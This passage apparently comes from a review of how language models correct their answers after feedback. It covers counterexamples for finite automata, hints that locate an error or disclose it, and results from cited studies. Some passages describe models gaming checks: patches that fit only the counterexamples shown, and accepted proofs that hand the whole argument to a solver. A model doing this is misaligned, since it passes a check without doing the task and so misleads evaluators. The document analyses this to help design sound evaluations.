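*Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) points out that this limit is the best possible. For example, a one-state machine that rejects everything and an $n$-state machine that accepts every string of $n-1$ or more letters first disagree at length $n-1$, which equals the limit of $1+n-2$. Counting pairs gives a much weaker limit of $mn-1$, because it relies only on the fact that a shortest route never visits a pair twice. For F2 and the correct machine, the two limits are 8 and 24, and the shortest counterexample has four letters.

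### What a bounded test can miss

The automata study tested all strings of up to six letters and 2,000 random strings of up to 15 letters. In an appendix, Shelat and colleagues write that equivalence between a DFA and a regular expression is "undecidable via finite testing alone". That would be true if the number of states were unknown, but the model's answer is a table of states, and the datasets contain a reference table for every problem. If each machine has five states, testing the 511 strings of up to eight letters is enough to decide whether they are equivalent. If each has 13, the limit rises to 24 letters and there are over 33 million strings to test, but a search over pairs of states examines at most 169 pairs. Equivalence of DFAs is decidable, and checking it for machines of this size takes a fraction of a second.

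The bounded test would have caught both example machines easily, since F1 gets 40 of the 127 strings with up to six letters wrong and F2 gets 11 wrong. It is less reliable for rarer errors. If a machine errs on one in a thousand of the long strings that the test draws, 2,000 draws will miss every error about 14% of the time. The test also can't catch errors that occur only in strings longer than those it checks. For example, a machine for L that wrongly rejected every string starting with fifteen `b`s would pass, because its shortest mistake has 16 letters. The reviewers who inspected the machines may have spotted some of these cases. Any they missed were counted as correct answers or successful repairs, which can only have made the scores too high. The effect is probably small, but an exact comparison would have removed the doubt with very little extra work.

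### Local patches and hidden strings

Suppose a tester tells the model that F2 wrongly accepts `aabab`. The correct fix is to redirect one transition, but the model might instead add two new states, A2 and P2, for strings that begin with `aa`, as this one does. A second `a` now leads to A2, and A2 and P2 behave as A and P should, but the old P still loops on `a`.

The patched machine rejects `aabab` and classifies every string that begins with `aa` correctly. Strings that begin with `ab` still go to the old P, so the machine still wrongly accepts `abab`, `abaab` and `ababa`. The patch has removed four of F2's 11 errors on strings of up to six letters.

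An exact checker rejects the patched machine and returns `abab` as a counterexample, which is enough for grading. To learn what kind of revision the model made, the tester can list the old machine's errors, show the model some of them and keep the rest hidden. Here the model saw one error, and its patch also fixed three of the ten hidden ones. A patch for `aabab` alone would have fixed none of the hidden errors, and a real repair would have fixed all ten. The tester should also look for new errors on strings that the old machine handled correctly, because a model may find the right transition but break something else.

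Shelat and colleagues write that they chose counterexamples that local patches could not fix. No finite list of strings can guarantee this by itself, because one can build a DFA that gives each listed string its own branch of states, classifies all of them correctly, and is wrong about nearly everything else. The revised DFA therefore has to be tested on other strings. Limiting the number of states also helps. If the prompt allows only five states, this rules out the seven-state patch, and any machine within that limit that agrees with L on all strings of up to eight letters must be correct.

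### Which strings to show

A single counterexample fits many possible rules. After `ba`, a model could conclude that it should accept every string that ends in `a`, or every string that contains both letters. The three strings in the published first hint for L, `ba`, `bba` and `baa`, fit almost as many rules, because they all end in `a` and all take the correct machine to Y and F1 to A. A model that accepted every string that starts with `b` and ends in `a` would satisfy the whole hint and still be wrong.

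The string `bab` would expose that mistake. It is also the shortest string that leads to the other pair of states on which these machines disagree, with the correct machine in Y and F1 in P. This suggests choosing strings by continuing the search after the first disagreement and taking one shortest string for each pair of states that disagree. The strings stay short enough to trace by hand, and each one leads to a different pair of states. This method gives `ba` and `bab` for F1, and `abab` and `ababa` for F2.

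Designers often want a hint to include both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted strings, but some machines make only one kind of error. F1 never accepts a string outside L, so all its counterexamples are wrong rejections, while all of F2's are wrong acceptances. A machine that accepts everything would fit a hint that contains only wrong rejections. To prevent this, designers can add a few strings that the model's machine already handles correctly and tell the model to keep them that way. For F1, `bb` is a good choice because a model would start to accept it if it overcorrected and accepted every string that starts with `b`. The hint should label these extra strings separately because they are not counterexamples.

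More strings also reveal more of the answer. With a label for each of the 511 strings of up to eight letters, a capable model could work out the five-state machine without looking at the expression, and the test would no longer measure self-correction. However many strings are shown, the designer should fix the rule for choosing them before the test begins and let a program apply it. Otherwise two models with the same faulty machine could get hints of different quality, which would appear in the results as a difference between the models.

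### How much a counterexample can teach

Research on learning automata from examples gives some idea of what counterexamples can achieve. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L\*, learns an unknown regular language by asking a teacher two kinds of question. Roy and Huang (2026) describe both in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. A membership query asks whether an example belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether the learner's current guess is right, and if it is wrong, the teacher replies with a counterexample.

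L\* always ends with the smallest correct DFA, without access to the regular expression. Each counterexample forces it to add at least one state, so for L it needs at most four counterexamples, along with answers to its membership queries. A model could therefore, in principle, repair its answer after a few counterexamples by learning the language from the strings, while still misreading the notation.

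The learner gets much of its information from membership queries, which ask whether a given string should be accepted. A model in a hint test cannot query the checker, but it has the expression and can label any string itself if it reads the expression correctly. Without membership queries, a counterexample can reveal very little or the whole answer. Suppose the target is a single secret string of ten letters from a two-letter alphabet, and the learner guesses the wrong string. The teacher can then choose between two valid counterexamples. If it returns the guessed string, which the learner's machine wrongly accepts, the learner eliminates only one of 1,024 possibilities. If it returns the secret string, which the machine wrongly rejects, the learner has the answer.

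Counterexample-guided program synthesis, a way of writing programs automatically, uses a similar loop. One component searches for a program that fits all the examples collected so far. A checker then looks for an input on which the program fails and adds it to the examples, and the search starts again. Roy and Huang describe an earlier system of this type by Camacho and McIlraith, which learns logical formulas and always picks the smallest one that fits. A system that chose automata the same way would not pick the seven-state patch of F2, because the correct machine fits every example and has only five states.

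A language model has no such guarantees. It may produce a larger machine, and it may undo an earlier repair, especially if each call starts from scratch and includes only the latest strings. A careful protocol repeats the earlier counterexamples in every later hint.

Roy and Huang's system shows how efficient well-chosen examples can be. It learns rules about events over time, such as "every pickup is followed by a delivery". It keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the labels so far, picks two that label some sequence of events differently, and gets the teacher's label for that sequence. They tested it on 36 target rules with a simulated teacher and as many as 5.1 million candidate formulas. Starting with ten labelled sequences, it needed on average 6.2 more to find the target. The teacher could also give hints in words about what the rule required, but correct hints reduced the number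 of queries by at most 16%, so most of the information came from the examples. Because this learner compares its candidates systematically and keeps every label, its results are closer to an upper limit on how efficiently a language model could learn than to a prediction of how it would perform.

### Feedback detail in planning experiments

A model may not use the information in a counterexample. Testing this requires varying how detailed the feedback is while keeping the same reliable checker and number of attempts. Stechly and colleagues did this with GPT-4, a model now several generations old, on 100 problems of each of four types: the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring, Blocksworld (finding a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order), and Mystery Blocksworld (the same kind of problem disguised with unrelated words).

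GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds per problem, and its prompt included all its earlier attempts. After a wrong answer it learned only that the answer was wrong, or also what the first error was, or what all the errors were. In a further condition, it received the original question 15 times with no feedback and no memory of earlier attempts, and the checker accepted any correct answer. These are the percentages of problems solved:

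| Problems | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that how detailed the feedback was often made little difference, and that much of the improvement came from having many guesses and a sound checker. Three of the four rows support this conclusion. In graph colouring, the first-error message gave a very concrete counterexample, naming two linked points with the same colour, but GPT-4 did no better with it than with fresh attempts. An earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), also found that detailed feedback improved GPT-4's plans little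 more than telling it only whether a plan was correct.

Blocksworld is a large exception. Telling GPT-4 the first error raised its score by 27 points over saying only that the answer was wrong, and by 19 points over fresh attempts. With 100 problems, these gains are far too large to be chance. The advantage vanished when the same kind of problem was disguised with meaningless terms. Perhaps GPT-4 could use an error message about blocks and tables but not one about meaningless terms, although it solved so few of the disguised problems that any effect would have been hard to see.

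The experiment also compared listing all the errors with reporting only the first. The full list scored two to four points lower each time, a difference within the range of chance. These results don't predict how a current model would respond to `ba`, but they show that when a model solves a problem right after receiving a precise counterexample, the reason can be the extra try rather than the counterexample.

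### Checkers for code and proofs

Program equivalence is undecidable in ordinary programming languages, meaning that no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. A checker for code therefore has to use tests, or a solver that covers all inputs within set limits, such as numbers of a fixed size and loops that run at most a certain number of times. The counterexample is an input on which the program gives the wrong output. A pass means only that the checker found no error within its limits. In code, a local patch is a program that hard-codes the expected outputs for the inputs in the hint, so a test needs many inputs that the model has never seen.

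A program can check a finished formal proof exactly, by confirming that each step follows from the rules. But a flawed proof may have a true conclusion, which has no counterexample. The checker can report the step that fails, but that is already an error-location hint. A sequence of hints that begins with counterexamples therefore has to be changed for proofs. The closest equivalent to a counterexample is a set of values for which a claim inside the proof is false.

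Wang and colleagues built a checker that finds values that make a model's claim false, but they left those values out of the feedback. They gave five models 200 tasks each. Each task was to prove that two short programs behave the same way. The programs were written in small invented languages with unusual symbols or reversed conditions. The checker verified each step of the proof, and a solver tested the claims that the model had assumed without proof. When the solver refuted a claim, the feedback told the model which condition had failed.

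With this help, the share of accepted proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 improved most, from 54.5% to 97.5%. Of the 210 runs that received feedback about refuted assumptions, 98 (46.7%) ended with an accepted proof, compared with 473 of the 669 runs (70.7%) that received feedback about misapplied rules. The missing values may explain the lower rate, but false claims may also be harder to fix than misapplied rules, and many runs received both kinds of feedback. The study did not measure whether the values would have helped, because no group of runs received them. A direct test would be to reveal the values for a random half of the same failed proofs.

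The overall gain also combines several effects. Of the 436 proofs that failed at first, 170 failed because the checker could not read them, and 126 of those eventually succeeded, partly through requests to correct the format. Models could submit up to three full proofs, and the best one counted, but no condition allowed the same number of attempts without feedback. The workflow rescued 303 of the 436 failures, yet the total number of accepted proofs rose by only 233, so about 70 proofs that had passed at first must have ended up rejected. This could happen because the models also had to fill gaps in proofs that had already passed, and could introduce errors in doing so.

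The rules for accepting a proof matter as much as the feedback. Wang and colleagues allowed a proof to contain unproved assumptions as long as the solver could confirm them. Of the 81 first attempts by GPT-6-Luna that passed, 38 derived nothing about the programs and left the whole argument to the solver. Wang and colleagues found this by recording how much of each proof the model had derived itself. If a hint test on proofs recorded only acceptance, a model could appear to repair a faulty step by turning it into an assumption.

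## Telling the model where the error is

The counterexample `abab` shows that F2 is wrong, but the model still has to trace the string through its machine to find the cause, which is the loop on `a` in state P. An error-location hint reduces the tracing needed, and a more precise hint reduces it further.

A location can be a stage of the work, such as reading the expression, choosing the states or filling in the transitions. In a written solution it is usually the first wrong step, or a span of text inside a step. In a DFA it can be a single transition. F2 could have any of these location hints:

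| Hint | Possible single changes left |
|---|---|
| "Your states are right, but one of your transitions is wrong." | 40 |
| "One of the two transitions out of P is wrong." | 8 |
| "The transition out of P on `a` is wrong." | 4 |

F2 has ten transitions, and each could lead to any of four other states, so there are 40 ways to redirect one of them. Only one of these, sending P to A on `a`, produces a correct machine. A model that guessed at random would succeed one time in 40 after the vaguest hint and one time in four after the most precise.

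None of the three hints reveals where the transition should lead; a hint that did would be an explicit disclosure. But naming the transition reveals more in a small machine than in a large one. It leaves 12 possible destinations in a machine with 13 states but only one in a machine with two states, which reveals the answer. A hint about P works only if the prompt includes the faulty machine.

### First errors, and errors with no single place

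Suppose the model explained F2 in writing and described P as "starts with `a` and contains a `b`". The loop on `a` follows from that description, since another `a` does not change whether the string contains a `b`. The first error in the reasoning is the description of P, but the error in the finished machine is a transition. A designer has to decide which of the two to point out in the hint.

For written reasoning, most researchers choose the first wrong step. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had annotators stop there because a later step can follow validly from an earlier mistake, which makes it unclear whether to call that step wrong. Choosing the first error also lets the model keep everything before it, since those steps are sound.

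Marking every error is harder to do consistently. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for marking the shortest span of text that contains each error. Under one rule, annotators mark an error and any further error it causes. Under another, they mark the further error only if it adds an independent mistake, so two careful people could follow the rubric and mark different spans.

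Some errors are not in any single place. F1, which lacks state B, goes wrong at the transition out of S on `b`, but redirecting that transition to another existing state cannot fix it. A hint that names only the transition could lead the model to try three options that cannot work.

Other answers can be repaired in several places. The seven-state patch of F2 already contains working copies of A and P, called A2 and P2. Any one of three changes would repair it: redirecting P on `a`, sending A to P2 on `b`, or sending S to A2 on `a`, which bypasses the faulty part completely. The designer can name any of these three transitions, but a model that changes one of the other two has still repaired the machine.

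### Where the locations come from

For a small automaton, a program can find the location of the error by brute force. It redirects each transition to every other state in turn and runs the exact comparison on each result. Even a 13-state machine has only 312 such changes. For F2, one of the 40 changes passes, so the error has a single location. For the seven-state patch, four of 84 changes pass, at three different transitions. For F1, none of the 24 changes passes, so a one-transition hint would be misleading.

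Written reasoning rarely allows an exact search for the error, so researchers have had people locate it. In four of the five tasks that Tyen and colleagues studied, at least three annotators read each solution. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.979 to 0.998, where 1 is full agreement. But the researchers had picked tasks in which mistakes are clear-cut, such as sorting words, and annotators would probably agree less about an advanced proof.

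A judge model is cheaper, but it may detect an error without identifying the right step. For *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct maths solutions and had a model replace one step in each with a plausible but invalid one. Three judges, all now old (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini), reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions and identified the exact step in 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions, so some of their correct reports were probably luck. Panels of judges may do better. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a group of open-weight models that deliberate together found reasoning defects more accurately than single Opus, Sonnet and Gemini models, at 8% to 16% of the cost.

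The location hint can also come from the tested model itself, but then it contains no outside information about where the error is. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026), four small open-weight models rated their confidence after every step of a maths solution. At their first wrong step, their average confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%.

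The model's internal activations may contain more information than its stated confidence. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 2B while it added numbers. The classifiers predicted with over 80% accuracy whether an intermediate result would be right. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and spoiled none of the right ones. This method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

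### Validating a judge before using it

Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge to find the first wrong step in thousands of solutions. Theron gave the judge the problem, a reference solution and the model's steps, but removed the confidence ratings so that they could not influence it. Before the main experiment, Theron set a pass mark of 60% exact agreement and tested the judge on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a public set of maths solutions in which annotators have marked the first wrong step. The judge identified the exact step in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions and came within one step in 94. It labelled 97 of the 100 correct solutions correct.

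*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual way to combine these two accuracies. If $a$ is the accuracy on faulty solutions and $c$ the accuracy on correct ones, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

A judge that always answered "no error" would have $a = 0$ and score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. Theron's judge scores about 91%. In a hint test, though, the checker has already found the answer wrong, so $a$ matters most. With $a$ at 85%, about 15 of every 100 location hints would name the wrong step.

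A good score on a public benchmark is not enough, because the judge may have seen the benchmark in training and its solutions may differ from those in the experiment. So Theron also located the first error by hand in 30 of the experiment's solutions, without looking at the judge's answers. Theron's answers matched the judge's on 28 of them. Because the sample is small, this result is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 79% to 98%, and only Theron did the checking.

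For automata, a designer could make as many practice items as needed by redirecting one transition in a correct machine and using the brute-force search to confirm that the error has only one possible location. The designer should also test the judge on some real mistakes from the models being studied, since planted ones may be easier or harder to spot.

### Repair from a known location

Tyen and colleagues published the best-known evidence that models could repair errors they could not find. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five simple tasks. They then asked several models to identify the first wrong step or say that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time.

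For the repair test, a program removed the first wrong step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then wrote a new step, with some randomness and up to eight tries to get one that differed from the original, and finished the solution from there. As a control, the program did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that PaLM 2 repaired, next to the percentage of solutions in which GPT-4 and a later model, OpenAI's o3, named the right location. The location figures come from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*

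| Task | GPT-4 locates | o3 locates | Repair from random step | Repair from first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 64.3 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 20.4 | 43.9 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 82.7 | 21.6 | 36.9 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 91.0 | 10.6 | 18.0 |
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 88.7 | 5.2 | 18.1 |

Giving PaLM 2 the true location of an error beat giving it a random location by 7 to 24 points on every task. But PaLM 2 still left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected on each task, so "can correct them" in the title overstates the result. The claim that models cannot find errors is out of date, since even o3, a 2025 model that is no longer among the leading ones, located most of them.

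PaLM 2 also never received a hint. Its prompt didn't mention an error, and the model continued from a correct beginning. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, point out that this requires only the abilities the model used to write the first solution. A model given a location hint in words instead has to read its own faulty step, accept that it is wrong and replace it.

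Samanta and colleagues had eight open-weight models write their reasoning in numbered steps and find their own errors. When an outside check showed that the final answer was wrong, the model named its first faulty step, and a program cut the solution there and let the model continue. The models corrected 34% more of their wrong solutions this way than when they had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text. Numbered steps evidently make an error easier to point to, which is a reason to ask for them in any hint test on written reasoning.

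### When location hints lowered the repair rate

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separated detecting, locating and correcting an error, and got a surprising result for location hints. Three older models answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K mathematics problems. Each model then tried to correct its wrong answers under several conditions:

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
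|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Model recognised its answer as wrong | 17 | 137 | 15 |
| Repaired without a hint | 5 (16.7%) | 45 (26.8%) | 43 (29.1%) |
| Repaired with a location hint | 8 (26.7%) | 26 (15.5%) | 19 (12.8%) |
| Repaired in up to three rounds of checking and re-solving | 6 (20.0%) | 114 (67.9%) | 90 (60.8%) |

Li writes in the abstract that location hints hurt all the models. The table contradicts this, because DeepSeek repaired three more answers with the hint than without it. A difference of three answers out of 30 is too small to show that the hint helped DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that the hint hurt. The drops for GPT-3.5 and Claude are much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

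The locations in the hints came from the models themselves, not from an answer key, and Li acknowledges that poor locations could explain the drop. Li does not report how often the models named the right step, even though locating errors is one of the three abilities in the study. Claude's locations were probably bad, since it had judged 133 of its 148 wrong solutions to be correct. The prompts may also have contributed to the drop. The prompt without a hint asks the model to check each step carefully, and the appendix does not include the prompt with the hint.

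A wrong location can greatly lower the repair rate. If, for illustration, GPT-3.5 repaired half of its errors when the hint gave the right step and none when it gave a wrong one, hints that were right 31% of the time would produce the 15.5% in the table. Li's experiment could therefore have shown a drop even if true locations nearly doubled GPT-3.5's repair rate.

### The error depth hypothesis

DeepSeek made the fewest errors and, without a hint, repaired the smallest share of them. To explain this, Li proposed the error depth hypothesis, which says that stronger models make fewer errors but "deeper" ones that are harder to correct. Calculation slips count as shallow, while misreading the problem and faulty logic count as deep. The idea is plausible, since a strong model has already avoided the easy mistakes.

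The evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30 errors, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 35%, and that range includes the rates of both weaker models. The labels for the types of error came from the tested models themselves:

| Error type | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread or wrongly set up | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Logic | 33% | 13% | 25% |
| Calculation | 22% | 62% | 37% |

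A model that misunderstands a problem may not realise it, and could easily label its mistake a calculation error. Li notes this weakness and suggests checking the labels against human ones. The labels may also cover only nine of DeepSeek's errors, since no count out of 30 comes to 44%, but 4, 3 and 2 out of nine give the percentages in its column.

Claude's results fit the hypothesis poorly. Claude labelled 63% of its own errors as deep, not far below DeepSeek's 77%, yet it had the highest repair rate without a hint. A better test would give several models the same wrong solutions, with error types that people had checked, and compare how often each model repaired them.

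### Marking the exact words

Min and colleagues compared different ways of showing a model where its errors are, using the same set of wrong answers. They had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, try to correct its wrong answers to competition-style maths problems. In every condition, they told the model that its answer was wrong and gave it up to three attempts. In three conditions, they also marked the suspected errors in its solution. One used exact spans from a small detector trained to find errors, another widened those spans to whole paragraphs, and the third used the reference labels.

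| Location in the hint | Repaired on first attempt | Repaired within three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Paragraphs, from the detector | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Exact spans, from the detector | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Exact spans, from the reference labels | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Min and colleagues emphasise that the model's repair rate with the detector's locations was 98% of its rate with the true ones, but with no location it was still 83%. The percentages all fit a set of 236 wrong answers, which would make the totals in the last column 40, 45, 47 and 48. If so, the detector's spans led to seven more repairs than giving no location, and the true spans to eight more, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

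On the first attempt, true spans raised the repair rate from 8.5% to 14.4%, and the rate was higher when the location was more precise. Most of this difference disappeared after two more attempts, so a protocol that allows several attempts per hint can hide much of the benefit of giving a location.

The "true" spans came from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. Human raters rated labels of this kind 4.63 out of 5 for maths and science, so most were probably right. Even when given these spans, GPT-4o-mini failed to repair about 80% of its errors, so finding the error was not its main difficulty on these problems.

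### Locating an error in the model's argument

In program verification, a solver can sometimes find the faulty step. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a tool that helps a model find loop invariants, which are statements that are true before a loop starts and after every round. Verifiers need them to prove what a program does.

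In one example, a counter $j$ starts at 1 and the loop runs as long as $j \le m$. The model proposed invariants that were true but too weak, because they left out the upper bound $j \le m+1$. LORIS then worked as follows:

1. A verifier reported which condition it could not prove.
2. The model wrote a step-by-step argument for that condition. One step claimed that $j = m+1$ when the loop ends.
3. A separate session of the model translated each step into a logical implication, here $j > m \Rightarrow j = m+1$.
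4. A solver found this implication invalid, since $j$ could be larger.
5. The feedback quoted the step and explained that its conclusion did not follow. The model then added the missing bound.

The feedback fully discloses the error in the argument, but it is only a location hint for the invariants, because the model still has to work out which invariant is missing.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs on 460 programs, while two earlier tools that gave the model counterexamples succeeded in 84.6% and 84.9%. Li, Yan and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback on reasoning works better than counterexamples alone. But LORIS also makes the model write out an argument, which might help by itself, and its successful runs used more text than those of the other tools. A fairer comparison would have the model write the same argument and then tell it only that the invariants had failed.

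The error locations were not perfect either. A manual check found that 90 of 108 translated steps were faithful to the original argument. A solver's result is exact for the formula it is given, but a bad translation can make it flag a sound step or miss a faulty one.

LORIS also failed on a program with a branch that can never run. The correct proof depends on noticing this, because the variable $y$ could become negative only in that branch. GPT-4.1 assumed that $y$ could be negative, and after the feedback it tried to repair its reasoning about negative values. Each hint about a local step kept it working from that false assumption. Similarly, if a model has misread L and is told that one transition is wrong, it might adjust that transition to fit its misreading.

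### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the location explains much of the disagreement. True locations improved repair in experiments by Tyen and colleagues, and on the first attempt in those by Min and colleagues. The large drops occurred when weak models supplied the locations themselves. Tyen and colleagues also mixed true locations with false ones. On most tasks, the repairs began to outweigh the damage to right answers once 60% to 70% of the locations were true.

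Theron inserted the sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", with the correct step number, after the first wrong step in a solution and let the model continue. The share of solutions that ended correctly rose in all four models, including from 21.4% to 37.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.0% to 43.0% in Phi-4. Inserting a low confidence rating at the same point, without mentioning an error, also helped.

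But when Theron placed a low rating after a correct step, the models often abandoned good work. Suppose a flag at a real error raises the success rate by $G$ points, a flag at a sound step lowers it by $L$ points, and a share $p$ of the flags are at real errors. Flagging then helps on average if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B with an instruction to re-examine its work when confidence was low, $G$ was 15.9 and $L$ was 22.8, so at least 59% of the flags had to be right. This threshold ranged from about 21% to 81% across the four models and two sets of instructions. A hint test starts from answers that are already wrong, so a false location cannot make a correct answer wrong, but it can prevent a correction the model would have made without the hint.

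How much a location hint helps also depends on the task. In F2, a true location leaves four options, and a model that understands L can easily pick the right one, so the hint is almost a full answer. In a competition problem, the hint can be nearly useless, because the model may still be unable to correct the line it points to. This makes it risky to compare repair rates at the location stage across different kinds of problem.

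Li's experiment would be worth repeating with human-checked error locations, and with deliberately false ones for comparison. This would be easy with automata, because the brute-force search finds the true location and any of F2's nine correct transitions can serve as a false one.

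## Telling the model what the error is

The most precise location hint for F2 names the transition out of P on `a` and goes no further. An explicit disclosure adds what is wrong there, and it can do so at four strengths:

| The disclosure gives | Hint for F2 | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The misconception | "You treated `bb` as any two `b`s, but they must be adjacent." | Find the transition that breaks this rule and redirect it |
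| The wrong element | "On `a`, your machine stays in P, although the last letter is no longer `b`." | Choose the state that P should lead to |
| The correction | "On `a`, P must go to A." | Change one transition and leave the other nine alone |
| The whole answer | The full transition table of the five-state machine | Copy the table |

A model that succeeds after being told what it misunderstood has turned a rule into transitions, which is a large part of the original task. It can do this even if the prompt omits its earlier machine, because it can apply the rule while building a new one.

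When the hint identifies which element is wrong, four destinations remain, as they do after the most precise location hint. But the model now has a basis for choosing among them, because the next state has to record that the last letter was `a`, and only A does. Success suggests that the model understands what its states stand for.

Once the model is given the correction, it only has to make the edit. Success shows that it can follow an instruction without introducing errors elsewhere in the table. Failure is more informative, because it suggests that the model cannot keep a small machine consistent even when told exactly what to change.

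A model can copy the whole answer without knowing anything about automata, and copying is just as easy for a language whose table the model could never have worked out. A model that copies the table correctly might still be unable to explain why the machine should reject `aabab`. This hint strength is mainly useful for checking that the model reads its hints and can produce a table in the required format.

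A hint of the same strength can require more changes on another machine. To correct F1, the model has to add state B, redirect one transition and write two new ones.

Each row of the table does not always help the model more than the row before it. For example, a model may build machines easily but misread $(a+ba)^*$. The misconception hint then supplies exactly what the model lacked. It contains no part of the machine, but it gives away the answer if the test is about reading regular expressions. The correction could fix the same machine and leave the misreading in place. Whether a hint leaks the answer therefore depends on which ability the test is supposed to measure.

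Naming a misconception also requires guessing what caused the error. The loop in P may come from reading `bb` as any two `b`s, but it may also be a slip in filling in the table. If the guess is wrong, the hint corrects a misconception the model didn't have. Shelat and colleagues' final prompt for L doesn't depend on such a guess, but it is weaker than all four disclosures.

### Detailed feedback with the answer masked

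*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully models use detailed feedback from a source that has the correct answer. It studied five models, all now old: Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), science questions (GPQA), and two sets of five-digit multiplications, one in base 16.

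After each wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. The prompt included all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. There were three types of feedback:

- Binary feedback told the model only that its answer was wrong.
- For self-generated feedback, the model itself saw the correct answer, and a worked solution if there was one, and wrote an explanation of its mistake.
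- For strong-model feedback, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation from the same information.

The feedback writer was instructed not to reveal the answer. As a safeguard, a program searched the feedback for the complete correct answer and replaced it with "[masked]". In multiple-choice tasks, it masked the correct letter in all its forms. In the multiplication tasks, it also masked the partial products, since a model that had those would only need to add them up.

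In the other tasks, the intermediate steps stayed visible, so the feedback could contain nearly the whole solution. Masking works poorly when the surrounding text determines the hidden part. For F2, "On `a`, P must go to [masked]" is only a location hint, but adding "the state for strings that end in `a`" makes it a full correction.

Jiang and colleagues compared the types of feedback on the three Llama models only, because of the cost of running Claude. These are the gains in percentage points of strong-model feedback over binary feedback after the last round:

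| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 (to 73.3%) | 10.6 (to 96.5%) |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which Maverick solved 22 with detailed feedback and 14 without. A score of 22 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to 86%. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but all three models improved on both tasks, so the detailed feedback almost certainly helped.

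GPQA questions have four options, so in the binary condition a model that crossed off each rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Maverick still had about 14% of the questions wrong at the end, which means it kept returning to options that had already been rejected. Jiang and colleagues often saw models repeat one or two options on the multiple-choice tasks. Some of the benefit of detailed feedback may come simply from moving a model off an answer it would otherwise repeat.

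Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Scores then levelled off below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy, the score an ideal model would get if it used all the feedback it received. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below their target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. On base-16 multiplication, no model got above 20%.

The paper refers to its analysis of persistent failures for how the target was calculated, but that analysis contains no formula. Jiang and colleagues mention that poor feedback lowers the target. They probably counted failures caused by poor feedback as unavoidable and most or all of the others as avoidable. On that reading, if a model ended at 80% and poor feedback explained a quarter of its failures, its target would be 95%. The gap would then depend entirely on how they classified the failures.

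### Why the failures persisted

Jiang and colleagues used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to classify the exchanges in which the two versions of Claude never reached the right answer. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for Claude 3.7 first, then the percentage for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking.

| Task | Feedback resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 / 62.8 | 28.0 / 30.8 | 7.4 / 6.4 |
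| TriviaQA | 72.4 / 71.7 | 25.0 / 28.3 | 2.6 / 0 |
| GPQA | 100 / 85.7 | 0 / 14.3 | 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

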